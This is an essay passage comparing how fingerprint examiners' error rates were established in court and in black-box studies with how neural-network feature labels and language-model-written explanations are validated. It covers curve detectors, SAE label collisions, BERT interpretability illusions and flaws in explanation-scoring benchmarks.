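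FBI witnesses distinguished the method's error rate, which they put at zero, from the error rate of practitioners. David Stoney, a forensic scientist who testified for the defense, objected that there can be no fingerprint examination without an examiner. Pollak agreed that practitioners' errors were the ones that mattered in court, but found little good evidence about them. Stephen Meagher, an FBI unit chief, had sent two latent prints and a defendant's exemplars to state agencies. Of the 39 that replied, according to figures the lawyers later corrected, 30 matched both prints, four matched one and five matched neither. Meagher then sent the nine agencies that had missed a match enlargements with the matching details marked, and all nine changed their answers. Marking the details is a normal way to teach, but it meant the second replies did not test whether the examiners could find the matches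 themselves.

Pollak allowed the examiners to show the prints to the jury and point out similarities and differences, but not to say whether the prints came from the same person. The jurors would have to make that judgment, the hardest step, with no training in it.

The government asked Pollak to reconsider. He agreed because he had relied on a transcript from another judge's hearing. He heard live witnesses over three days in February, and on March 13 he reversed himself and admitted the opinions.

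The government's main new evidence was the FBI's proficiency testing. Between 1995 and 2001, FBI examiners took 447 tests and made four errors, only one of which was a false identification. Allan Bayle, who had spent 25 years at New Scotland Yard, testified that the test prints were much clearer than prints from crime scenes and that too few of them were impossible to identify. He said that if he gave his experts such tests, "they'd fall about laughing". Pollak agreed that the tests were not demanding enough.

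His reversal therefore rested mostly on other grounds. He now treated fingerprint examination as a technical field, like accident reconstruction or art appraisal, so he no longer held it against examiners that their journals were not scientific. The FBI's requirements of a college degree, two years of training and a certifying examination reassured him about standards. He had earlier contrasted the FBI's practice with England's sixteen-point minimum, but he had since learned that England abandoned the minimum in 2001. (An English court had found that the rule went back to a French paper based on forged prints.) He answered the concern about subjectivity by noting that courts often hear opinions from engineers and others that depend partly on experience.

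Pollak still found that nobody had properly tested ACE-V. But he saw no evidence that FBI examiners had an unacceptably high error rate, and he thought excluding their opinions until researchers had done that testing would "make the best the enemy of the good".

This reasoning is weak because errors in casework are seldom discovered. Meagher testified that he often did not learn how a trial ended after he gave evidence. Even a conviction would do little to show that his identification was correct, because the jury may have relied on it. The defense could hardly cite FBI errors that nobody had discovered.

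### Counting the errors

In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified a print from the Madrid train bombings as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI committee that later reviewed the science recommended testing how well examiners perform. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the resulting black-box study. In such a study, many examiners judge items with known answers, and researchers count their errors regardless of how they reasoned. Researchers have since given similar blind tests to AI auditors.

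The study tested 169 practicing examiners, most of them volunteers, with a median of ten years' experience. Each received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, of which 520 were true matches and 224 were not. The researchers made the non-matching pairs hard by searching a database of more than 58 million people for similar prints. Examiners saw the latent print first and judged whether it was usable before seeing the exemplar. They could not go back to an earlier pair.

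The examiners made 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints in which they had judged the latent print good enough for an identification. Six of these ended in a false identification, or false positive, a rate of 0.1%. Five examiners made these errors, and no two made the same one, so an independent second opinion would probably have caught them all. False exclusions, or false negatives, were more common, at 7.5% of comparisons of matching prints, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. Ulery and colleagues point out that examiners work in a culture that treats a false identification as the more serious mistake.

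The study provided the kind of evidence that Pollak had lacked. NIJ, the research agency of the US Justice Department, writes that it had an immediate and lasting effect in the courts. Two of its four authors worked for the FBI Laboratory, which has an obvious interest in the result, but other studies have had similar results. According to *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*, a test of 226 examiners on palm prints found 0.7% false identifications and 9.5% false exclusions.

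A later study tested whether fingerprint examiners' performance had changed. According to the invitation to examiners, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), the exemplars would come from searches of the FBI's newer database, Next Generation Identification. Each of 156 examiners received 100 pairs, as To and Cuellar describe in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (2026). In the results, which Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues published in 2025, false identifications made up 0.2% of the responses to non-matching pairs, and false exclusions made up 4.2% of the responses to matching pairs. The response totals used for both percentages include latent prints that the examiners rejected as unusable. Without those prints, the false exclusion rate is about 5%, still somewhat below the 2011 figure, though the two studies used different prints.

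### Whether examiners agree with themselves

About seven months after the first test, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of the examiners on 25 pairs each had already judged, without telling them the pairs were repeats (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive", but a few were reversals. In a sample of matching pairs, 9 of 265 correct identifications became false exclusions on the second attempt.

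Examiners repeated none of the four false identifications that the researchers retested, but they repeated 68 of 226 false exclusions (30%). Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have repeated only 19%, so a second examiner should catch more of these errors than the first examiner would by repeating the comparison. They calculate that if another examiner checked every exclusion without knowing the first result, the rate of uncaught false exclusions in this group would fall from 8.8% to 1.7%. Laboratories routinely verify identifications, but practice varies for exclusions, and the verifier usually knows the first examiner's answer.

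The examiners' difficulty ratings were a partial guide to how reliable their decisions were. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated as moderate or easier, and 69% of those they had rated as difficult. But they had rated only two of the six false identifications as difficult, and their ratings did not predict which false exclusions they would repeat.

Much of the disagreement between examiners occurred on the same prints that individual examiners judged inconsistently, which suggests that it came more from borderline cases than from fixed differences of opinion. Some differences do come from the examiners themselves. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute variation among examiners to implicit personal thresholds for a decision, so two examiners can see the same evidence and give different answers because one requires more of it. They add that the three possible conclusions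 do not represent precisely what examiners think.

In earlier work that Ulery and colleagues cite, the number of ridge details an examiner noticed also changed between test and retest. These results suggest that judgment begins before the evaluation, whereas Pollak's first ruling, relying on government witnesses, had treated everything up to that point as objective description.

### Experts, novices and the conditions for skill

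A low error rate might only mean that the task is easy. To check this, Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy gave 37 qualified examiners and 37 untrained people 36 pairs of prints each in *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise* (2011). A third of the pairs matched, a third were lookalikes from a database search, and the rest were non-matching prints paired at random. The examiners wrongly matched 0.7% of the lookalikes, and the novices 55%. The gap was smaller on true matches, of which the examiners correctly identified 92% and the novices 75%.

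The skill therefore seems to consist mostly of not being misled by a strong resemblance. Jurors are novices, and under Pollak's first ruling they would have had to make this decision themselves, although with an examiner to point out the details.

Experience produces skill of this kind only under certain conditions. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly, agreed on two in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The situation must contain cues that are regularly related to the outcome, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders can meet both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first because the available cues predict too little. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor sign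 of skill, since people can feel sure of a judgment that has little basis.

Fingerprints meet the first condition well. Ridge patterns are stable, and a clear print contains a lot of information about its source. The second condition is more doubtful. A trainee who works on prints with known answers can learn of a mistake the same day, but an examiner doing casework may never learn of one. Twenty years of casework may therefore add much less to an examiner's skill than people would expect.

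Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks but not others. The gap between false identifications and false exclusions may be an example. Examiners probably get even less feedback about exclusions than about identifications, because a wrongly excluded person will keep quiet, while a wrongly identified one has good reason to protest. Deliberate caution about identifications could also produce some of the gap, and the studies do not separate the two explanations. In either case, the conditions indicate only where to expect skill and do not provide an error rate.

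### Misleading context

Participants in a black-box study see only two images, but in casework an examiner may also hear that the suspect has confessed or that a respected colleague has already found a match. Dror, Charlton and Péron tested the effect of such information in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006). For each of five experienced examiners, they found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague then presented the pair as the prints from the Mayfield error, which implied that they did not match, and asked the examiner to ignore this context and judge only the prints.

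Only one of the five still called the pair a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

Five people are a small sample, and some of them might have changed their minds without any story. But examiners in the later retest changed only about 11% of their identifications. At that rate, the probability of four or more changes out of five by chance is less than one in a thousand. The story was also unusually strong, because the examiners heard that the FBI had already got this pair wrong.

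In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton gave six examiners prints from their own past cases, some with milder misleading information, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. Six of the 48 new judgments differed from the examiners' earlier ones. Four of these were among the 24 judgments made with misleading information, and two were among the 24 made without it. The difference is in the expected direction but far too small to be conclusive.

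This research bears on verification. At the hearing in Pollak's court, the psychologist Ralph Haber said that verification should be called "ratification" if the second examiner knows the first result. In the Mayfield case, other examiners confirmed the false identification. The low error rates from black-box studies were measured on examiners who did not know another examiner's result, so a laboratory that wants to claim those rates has a reason to withhold that result from its own examiners.

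### The demand for error rates, and the replies

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers that advised the White House, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The council said that experience, judgment and good professional practice, including certification and codes of ethics, cannot substitute for evidence of how often a method gives the wrong answer. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, PCAST required empirical proof that a method is accurate, repeatable and reproducible, and recommended black-box studies for methods that depend on subjective decisions.

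By that standard, the FBI's proficiency tests, its training program and Bayle's faith in ACE-V would not have shown Pollak what he needed to know. But PCAST did accept fingerprint examination as valid in principle, based on two black-box studies, one by Ulery and colleagues and the other from a police laboratory in Florida (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014, *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*). PCAST wanted jurors to hear that the rate of false identifications might be as high as 1 in 306 based on the first study and 1 in 18 based on the second. Both figures are upper confidence limits, which allow for chance error in the samples. The Florida study recorded 42 false identifications, most of which may have been clerical errors.

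PCAST also distinguished the validity of a method from an individual examiner's use of it. For the latter, it asked for evidence that the examiner had done well in suitable proficiency tests and had not seen irrelevant information about the case.

The FBI, whose laboratory employs many examiners, replied that PCAST had invented its own criteria for validity without showing that scientists accepted them, and had overlooked relevant research. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that the Justice Department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility. In a 2021 statement, the department denied that black-box studies were the only way to validate a method or establish an error rate. It also argued that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case.

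The last argument is correct, but it is a reason to test more laboratories and examiners, not to accept experience in place of a test. The FBI's appeal to other research is stronger when that research addresses whether examiners' decisions are valid, and often it does not. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* lists a growing literature on lifting prints, measuring image quality and building statistical models, and describes most of it as less relevant to that question.

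### What the error rates leave open

A print either came from a given finger or did not, but researchers cannot know in advance a correct answer to whether it contains enough detail to justify a conclusion. Ulery and colleagues therefore did not count "inconclusive" responses as errors, although they kept them in the total. Counting these responses differently gives very different error rates from the same data.

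| How the "inconclusive" responses count | False identifications | False exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not as errors | 0.15% | 7.5% |
| Left out entirely | 0.17% | 10.9% |
| As errors | 11.3% | 38.6% |

PCAST left inconclusive answers out of its error rates, which makes little difference to the rate of false identifications. Counting them all as errors is too harsh, because some prints are too poor to support a conclusion. But if none count as errors, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have a perfect score. Tangen and colleagues avoided the problem by using a confidence scale that made participants choose between match and non-match. The 8% of matches that their examiners missed may therefore include pairs they would have called inconclusive at work.

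The tests also differed from casework in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. The lookalikes were harder than most comparisons, and nobody verified the results, so the studies may overstate the errors that reach a court. But most participants were volunteers and all of them knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful. A large majority of those who answered a survey considered the 2011 prints representative of casework, but the survey recorded only their opinions.

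Unanswered items also make the measured error rate less certain. In the 2022 study, 156 examiners with 100 pairs each could have produced 15,600 responses, but the analysis used 14,224. If examiners tend to leave the hardest pairs unanswered, the measured rate will be too low.

The obvious remedy is to slip test items into an examiner's ordinary work. Ulery and colleagues thought this might be infeasible for agencies that handle mostly physical evidence. In the survey reported in *How do latent print examiners perceive blind proficiency testing?* (Gardner, Kelley and Neuman, 2022), some examiners called such tests completely unnecessary and others called them absolutely necessary. Real casework alone is not enough to measure accuracy, because the correct answers are unknown. CSAFE, a research center for forensic statistics, describes a study of 20,494 latent prints that 17 examiners in one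 laboratory handled in 2018. Researchers could use these data to measure how much the examiners' conclusions differed, but not to determine which were correct.

A jury cannot tell from a sound error rate alone how likely a particular identification is to be correct, because that also depends on what share of the compared pairs are true matches. In the 2011 study, about two-thirds of the pairs were true matches, and 99.8% of identifications were correct. If a computer search instead returned twenty candidates, one of whom left the print, about 96% of identifications would be correct at the same error rates.

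The studies provide the least evidence about individual examiners. In the 2011 study, each participant made, on average, only 24 comparisons that could have led to one of the false identifications in the 0.1% figure. An examiner who made no such error in 24 comparisons could still have a true error rate of almost 12%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 300 comparisons without an error. The group average can't replace this missing data because examiners differ. Some of them, for example, made a disproportionate share of the false exclusions. The researchers kept the results anonymous and did not tell participants their scores, so the examiners who made the errors did not find out.

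## Feature labels written by people

Researchers could count fingerprint examiners' errors because they knew which finger had left each print. Nobody has such an answer key for the features of an ordinary trained network, because training produced them and no engineer decided what each one would stand for. So people who label features have had to support their labels in other ways, such as running many checks on a few features or showing that a colleague agrees.

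### Ten neurons studied for months

Researchers have checked the curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1 far more than they check most features. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten such neurons in one layer. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They had picked a favorable case, since a program can easily draw artificial curves and the neurons are only a few layers from the input.

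"Curve Detectors" separates four claims that the label "curve detector" can contain. The first is that curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to accompany them. The second is that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colors and textures. The third is that it has no unrelated second function, and the fourth is that the ten neurons together cover every orientation. A label can be right on some of these points and wrong on others. The dispute over the cat-and-car neuron, for instance, is about the third.

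Including the checks that Olah and colleagues list, the evidence came from nine sources, some of which depend more on the analyst's judgment than others.

| Evidence | What the analyst judges by eye |
|---|---|
| Images generated to activate the neuron strongly | What the images show |
| Photographs that activate it | What they have in common |
| Pictures of the earlier neurons that made it fire | Whether they show a curve |
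| Photographs labeled without sight of the activations | Whether each one contains a curve |
| Photographs rotated step by step | Only which ones to start from |
| Artificial curves and angles | Nothing, once someone has chosen the shapes |
| Incoming weights | Whether they amount to a curve-finding procedure |
| Use by later neurons | What those later neurons detect |
| Replacement circuit built by hand | Little, since the comparison is between activations |

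The first two take the least effort, and both can mislead. Cammarata and colleagues wrote that reading generated images is "a bit of a skill". The neuron they studied most closely was 3b:379. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so a hasty analyst might have called it a clock detector. They ruled this out by calculating how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed and turning the result into a picture. The picture traced the curves in the photograph, but someone still had to look at it and recognize a curve.

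The hand-labeled photographs came closest to a blind test of the label. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into four groups (curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, and curve facing another way) without knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron, so he could not adjust his answers to fit the theory. The groups matched the activations well, but the neuron also fired on many images that he had not classed as curves. The team examined the contribution pictures for these images, found subtle curves in many of them, and decided that he had missed them. He had looked at so many curves by then that he was seeing afterimages. The team suggested that the neuron was a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases.

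That may be true, but if the team blames the labeler whenever his judgment doesn't match the neuron's response, few results could count against the neuron's label. The contribution pictures are also weak evidence about who was right. They show the neurons of the previous layer, which include simpler curve and line detectors, so they will tend to contain curves whenever those neurons fired. A second person, rested and equally blind, could have checked whether the subtle curves were visible in the photographs, but the study describes only Cammarata's labels.

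A labeler's mistakes matter more when what he is looking for is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one image in 1,000 contains a clear curve at the right angle, and that the labeler wrongly sees one in 1% of the others. He will report about ten false curves for every real one. Cammarata and colleagues cited this kind of error as a reason for not publishing the share of curves that the neuron detects. Instead, they calculated that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation over the dataset. They attributed the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. That is plausible, but a neuron with a minor second function could produce the same figure.

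The artificial curves avoid the problem because the program that draws them fixes their radius and orientation. Some activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average. To see whether the neurons would respond to any shape with the right slant, the team drew angles and gradually rounded them off. The response grew as the angles came closer to curves. Barely visible changes to the drawings could also shift the activation by several standard deviations, which nobody would guess from the label. The team acknowledged that they could not draw every possible shape, so the tests excluded only the alternatives that somebody had thought of.

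In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a replacement circuit by setting the weights of a small network by hand, following the procedure they thought they had found in InceptionV1. Their neurons responded to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations much as InceptionV1's did. If they had seriously misread the weights, the responses would probably have differed visibly. But because the comparison used drawn curves, it could not show whether InceptionV1's neurons also respond to something else.

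Nobody can spend months on each of a million features, so it matters how often first impressions are right. Cammarata and colleagues reported that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, which is encouraging, but one success is little evidence of how often that happens. The same article gives a counterexample from the next layer, a neuron that looked like a curve detector with some confusing extra responses until photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They called this a good example of how interpretability "can be subjective". Olah and colleagues had also relied on generated images when they interpreted the cat-and-car neuron, and Cammarata has since abandoned that interpretation.

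Later work still relied heavily on the easier methods. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to the same network, mainly used photographs and generated images, with artificial curves as an additional check on curve detectors.

### Hundreds of features with short labels

Brief labels raise a different problem, which is that a label can be true and still say too little. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalyzed 722 SAE features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. An expert had labeled them for an earlier project on circuits, usually in three words or fewer. (McCann's counts for the two models add up to 747, and the single duplicate he mentions does not explain the difference.)

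The 722 features have only 235 distinct labels. 129 of the labels belong to one feature each, and the other 593 features (82.1%) share a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", is on 101 features from 18 places in the two models. The next most common are "plural animate nouns", on 36 features, and "promotes singular verbs", on 25.

McCann measured the loss in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the number of candidates in half. To pick out one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, since nine halvings can separate 512 candidates and ten can separate 1,024. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. Averaged over all the features, the remaining uncertainty is

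H = Σ (n / 722) × log₂ n

where the sum runs over the 235 labels. A label with one feature adds nothing, because log₂ 1 is zero. "Plural nouns" adds (101 / 722) × 6.66, or about 0.93 bits. The total is 2.85 bits, so the labels supply 6.65 of the 9.5 bits, or 70%, and one label accounts for a third of what is missing.

Since 2 to the power 2.85 is about 7.2, the labels leave the reader with roughly seven candidates on average. That average is taken on a logarithmic scale, and few features have close to seven candidates. Each of the 129 unique labels leaves a single candidate, while "plural nouns" leaves 101. An ordinary average of the number of candidates would be above 20.

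Whether this is a fault depends on what the label is for. A catalogue gives every feature a number, so nobody needs the label to find it, and many features can correctly share a label, just as a library can correctly classify 101 books under gardening. McCann concedes that some of the repetition could be harmless redundancy, since the same idea may appear at several points in a model as it processes a sentence. His sample probably also exaggerates the overlap. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural forms, so the features come largely from one area of grammar. A random sample from a whole dictionary might share labels much less often.

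The objection matters more when researchers use a label to explain behavior. If they report that the model uses a "plural nouns" feature to choose a verb, they could mean any of 101 features, which may differ in ways that affect the verb. The annotator recorded some of these differences in notes, which mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages, and one case where the annotator was unsure whether the pattern was spurious. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have notes that hedge the label with words such as "mostly" or "except". Anyone who copies only the label loses these qualifications.

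McCann proposes testing whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones. The tester finds passages that activate the feature but not its neighbor, and passages that activate the neighbor but not the feature, then checks whether the label helps to tell the two sets apart. A label that fits both features equally well would do no better than chance. An analyst could also look at the neighboring features before any test, much as the tire expert in *Kumho Tire* should have looked at more ordinary tires.

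### Labels that fail on other text

A label can also fit every passage the analyst read but fail on the next one. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For each neuron, the researchers listed the ten sentences from each of four collections that activated the neuron most strongly.

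Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and often began with a date. Its top sentences from novels described people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. An analyst with only one of these collections could have written a confident label that the other two contradicted. Across the four collections, the neurons examined showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

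Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, meaning arbitrary combinations of neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of these directions, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. So seeing a theme in a direction's top sentences is poor evidence that the network uses that direction to represent the theme.

Their explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences farthest out in any direction therefore often come from one small cluster and resemble each other, whatever the direction stands for. A person looking for a theme finds the theme of that cluster. In another collection, a different cluster lies farthest out in the same direction, so the person finds a different theme.

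Some directions do seem to have a stable meaning, since some words became steadily more or less frequent along them in all four collections. The experiment also tested only neurons and random directions in one old model, whereas researchers designed sparse autoencoders partly to find cleaner units. The paper's advice to test a label on several kinds of text still applies to SAE features.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of the AI company Anthropic's work on SAE features using a public model, Llama 3.1. They could extract features and use them to influence the model, but they saw unexpected activations and had trouble telling features with similar themes apart. In the title's example, the label "coffee" fails because the feature also activates on coffins. One possible reason is that both words begin with "coff", which an analyst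 who had read only passages about coffee would have no reason to suspect. Language models write most labels for dictionaries of this size, but a person could make the same mistake from the same passages.

Ronge and colleagues adopt two conditions for saying that a feature represents a concept. The feature must activate reliably when the concept appears in the text, and changing the feature must change the concept's role in the model's output. The coffin example counts against the first condition. Anthropic had illustrated the second by turning a "transit infrastructure" feature up to five times its maximum. When someone then asked the best way to a grocery store down the street, the model's advice changed from walking to walking across the bridge. A person who labels a feature only from passages that strongly activate it has checked neither condition properly, because those passages are only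 some of the text that activates it and don't show its effects. One striking demonstration of a feature's effects may not generalize, because the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

### How far two analysts agree

If one person's label is doubtful, an obvious step is to ask a second person. Liu, Li and colleagues did this in *From Input to Output* (September 2026). They built a language-model agent that interprets an SAE feature in three parts: what activates it, what it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. Two researchers with SAE experience then reviewed the agent's interpretations of 40 features, without seeing each other's answers or the scores the system had given itself.

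The reviewers rated how plausible each proposed connection was on a five-point scale, and a four or five counted as a pass. They agreed on whether the connection passed for 37 of the 40 features (92.5%, kappa = 0.826). They also sorted each connection into one of three categories. "Equivalent" means the feature responds to and promotes the same concept, "Shift" means it responds to one concept and promotes a related one, and "Break" means the evidence supports no connection. They chose the same category for 28 features (70%, kappa = 0.576).

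Anyone who knows kappa and the raw agreement can rearrange the formula for kappa to find the agreement expected by chance:

chance = (observed − κ) / (1 − κ)

This is (0.925 − 0.826) / 0.174, or about 57%, for the pass decisions and (0.70 − 0.576) / 0.424, or about 29%, for the categories.

The second figure, chance agreement of 29%, shows that the two reviewers used the three categories at different rates. If their rates had been the same, chance agreement would have been at least one third, its value when both reviewers use all three categories equally often. Suppose that one reviewer called 50% of the features Equivalent, 40% Shift and 10% Break, while the other called 20% Equivalent, 40% Shift and 40% Break. Chance agreement would be 30%, close to the real figure. These two reviewers could agree on at most 70% of the features, even if they understood every feature in the same way, because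 one needs much more than the other to accept a connection. The actual rates may have been quite different, but personal thresholds like those of fingerprint examiners would produce this kind of gap.

The categories make disagreement likely. Liu and colleagues classify a feature that responds to construction materials and promotes words like "mortar" and "limestone" as Equivalent. They classify one that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai" as Shift. A reasonable person could reverse either decision. If each feature had one correct category, the 12 disagreements would mean that the reviewers were wrong at least 15% of the time on average. But if the boundary between the categories is vague, some of the disagreements may not be errors.

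The sample is also small. With 40 features, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 98% for the pass decisions and from about 53% to 83% for the categories.

More importantly, the reviewers judged interpretations that the agent had already written instead of writing their own, which makes agreement easier. A fingerprint examiner who verifies a match knowing the first examiner's conclusion is in a similar position. Both reviewers could have accepted a persuasive but mistaken interpretation. The 92.5% figure therefore measures how similarly two experts judge plausibility, not whether they would have reached the same interpretation from the raw evidence.

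The annotators in the BERT study read the sentences with no proposed answer. Two people examined each set of ten without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. For the neurons, they disagreed about whether there was a pattern in only 2 of the 25 sets (8%). But the same neurons showed different patterns in different collections, so this agreement is only partly reassuring.

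For the random directions, the two annotators agreed on 27 of 33 sets (82%), and in all 27 both saw a pattern. Their pooled answers were "pattern" 91% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 83% agreement, and kappa is slightly below zero. The high agreement came almost entirely from a shared readiness to see patterns. For the neurons, kappa is about 0.70, although this depends heavily on three sets in which neither annotator saw a pattern.

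Individual annotators also differed in how many patterns they found. One found 23 in 40 directions, and another found 40 in 25 directions. They looked at partly different material, which may explain some of the gap. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspected that annotators had imagined some of the patterns.

Even this study did not measure how often two people give a feature the same label. It counted two annotators as agreeing if both found a pattern, even if one wrote "military history" and the other "dates". The curve-detector study, the labels that McCann analyzed and the work of Liu and colleagues do not provide this figure either.

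It would be useful to know how often competent people, working separately, give compatible labels to the same feature. If their labels were often incompatible, users would know not to trust any one of them. Frequent agreement would show that a label does not depend on one person's habits, but not that it is correct. If an error comes from reading one collection of text, adding more analysts would not expose it. Giving them different passages might, because their labels would then disagree.

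Anyone with access to the network can check exactly whether a feature activates on a new passage, which allows a partial test of a label's accuracy even though nobody has a record of the feature's true meaning. Several analysts label the same features separately. Other people, who see only the labels, then predict which new passages will activate each feature, and the experimenter counts the mistakes. Cammarata's 800 images were a test of this kind for one neuron, with one labeler who already knew the theory. The new passages should come from several sources and include awkward cases, such as coffins for a coffee feature and "children" for a plural one.

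## Feature explanations written by language models

A dictionary can contain millions of features, too many for people to label and then test each label on new passages, so researchers usually have language models do both. One model writes the label, and another uses the label to predict which passages will activate the feature. The resulting score resembles the error rate that human labels lack, but its reliability depends on the test used to produce it.

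### How the scores work

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023, when they had GPT-4 explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. It has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and record how strongly the feature activates on each token (a word or part of a word).
2. Show a language model, the explainer, some passages that activate the feature strongly, with the activating tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
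3. Give a second model, the scorer, only this label and some test passages, and ask it to predict the feature's activations.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The explainer saw 15 passages with marked words such as "circular" and "round", and wrote a label about words for round shapes. The scorer then had to pick which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. One described a crater with a circular structure, which is easy to judge. Another mentioned the eleventh round of a competition. The label suggests that this passage should not count, but it would activate a feature that responds to the word "round" in any sense.

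In the original version, called simulation, the scorer predicts a number p for every token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations a:

r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[ Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)² ]

Here ā and p̄ are averages, and the sums run over every token in the test passages. Suppose a feature's activations on "the dogs and cats slept" are 0, 8, 0, 6, 0. A scorer given the label "animals" might predict 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, which gives r = 0.98. Given the label "cats", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, which gives r = 0.46. Multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number doesn't change r, so the scorer needs to predict the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

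Simulation is expensive, and Paulo and colleagues (2025) added two cheaper yes-or-no tests. In detection, the scorer reads a passage and decides whether the feature activates anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage carry marks, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. A common measure for both is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

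A scorer that labeled every passage as activating would be right on 80% of a test with 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

Huang and colleagues objected in 2023 that an explanation can have a high simulation score and still miss the neuron's causal role. All three scores compare a label with what activates the feature. Ronge and colleagues also required a test of what the feature does to the model's output, which none of these scores provides.

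### A rule that never reads the label

A more basic question is whether a high score shows that the label helped the scorer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. The main sample had 500 randomly chosen features from one SAE for GPT-2 small. It included 1,001 test runs, nearly all by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

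The passages in these tests are 17 tokens long. Neuronpedia's software cuts each activating passage around the point of strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token, the center, in 91.3% of them, and that token almost always has a mark. In the non-activating passages, the software uses a random number generator to choose which tokens to mark, and it restarts the generator from the same value each time. The marks therefore keep falling in the same places, which almost never include the center.

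Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" if the center token has a mark. The rule uses neither the label nor the text, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. A second rule reached 0.969 using only the number of marks, which averages 3.6 in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones.

If every matching pair in a fingerprint study arrived in a blue folder, the scores would not prove that the examiners could compare prints, even if they did the work honestly. Other public test data have similar flaws, as the table shows.

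| Test data | What the rule uses | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (fuzzing) | Whether the center token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (fuzzing) | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B (fuzzing) | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL (simulation) | Whether the passage is among the first five | 0.227 | 0.160 |

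The fuzzing figures are balanced accuracies, while the OpenAI figures are correlations. OpenAI's files list first the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly, so a rule that predicts activity only in those five does better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used this cue. Chen thought of the rule only after seeing the data. The Gemma figures come from only 12 features.

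The 0.979 figure is less certain because Neuronpedia did not store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the published code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks on non-activating passages had instead fallen at random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would hit the center about 21% of the time, and the center rule would wrongly accept those passages. Its average balanced accuracy would then be 0.880, still above the models' 0.838, but it would beat the models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.16). The counting rule does not depend on where the marks fall, so its 0.969 is unaffected.

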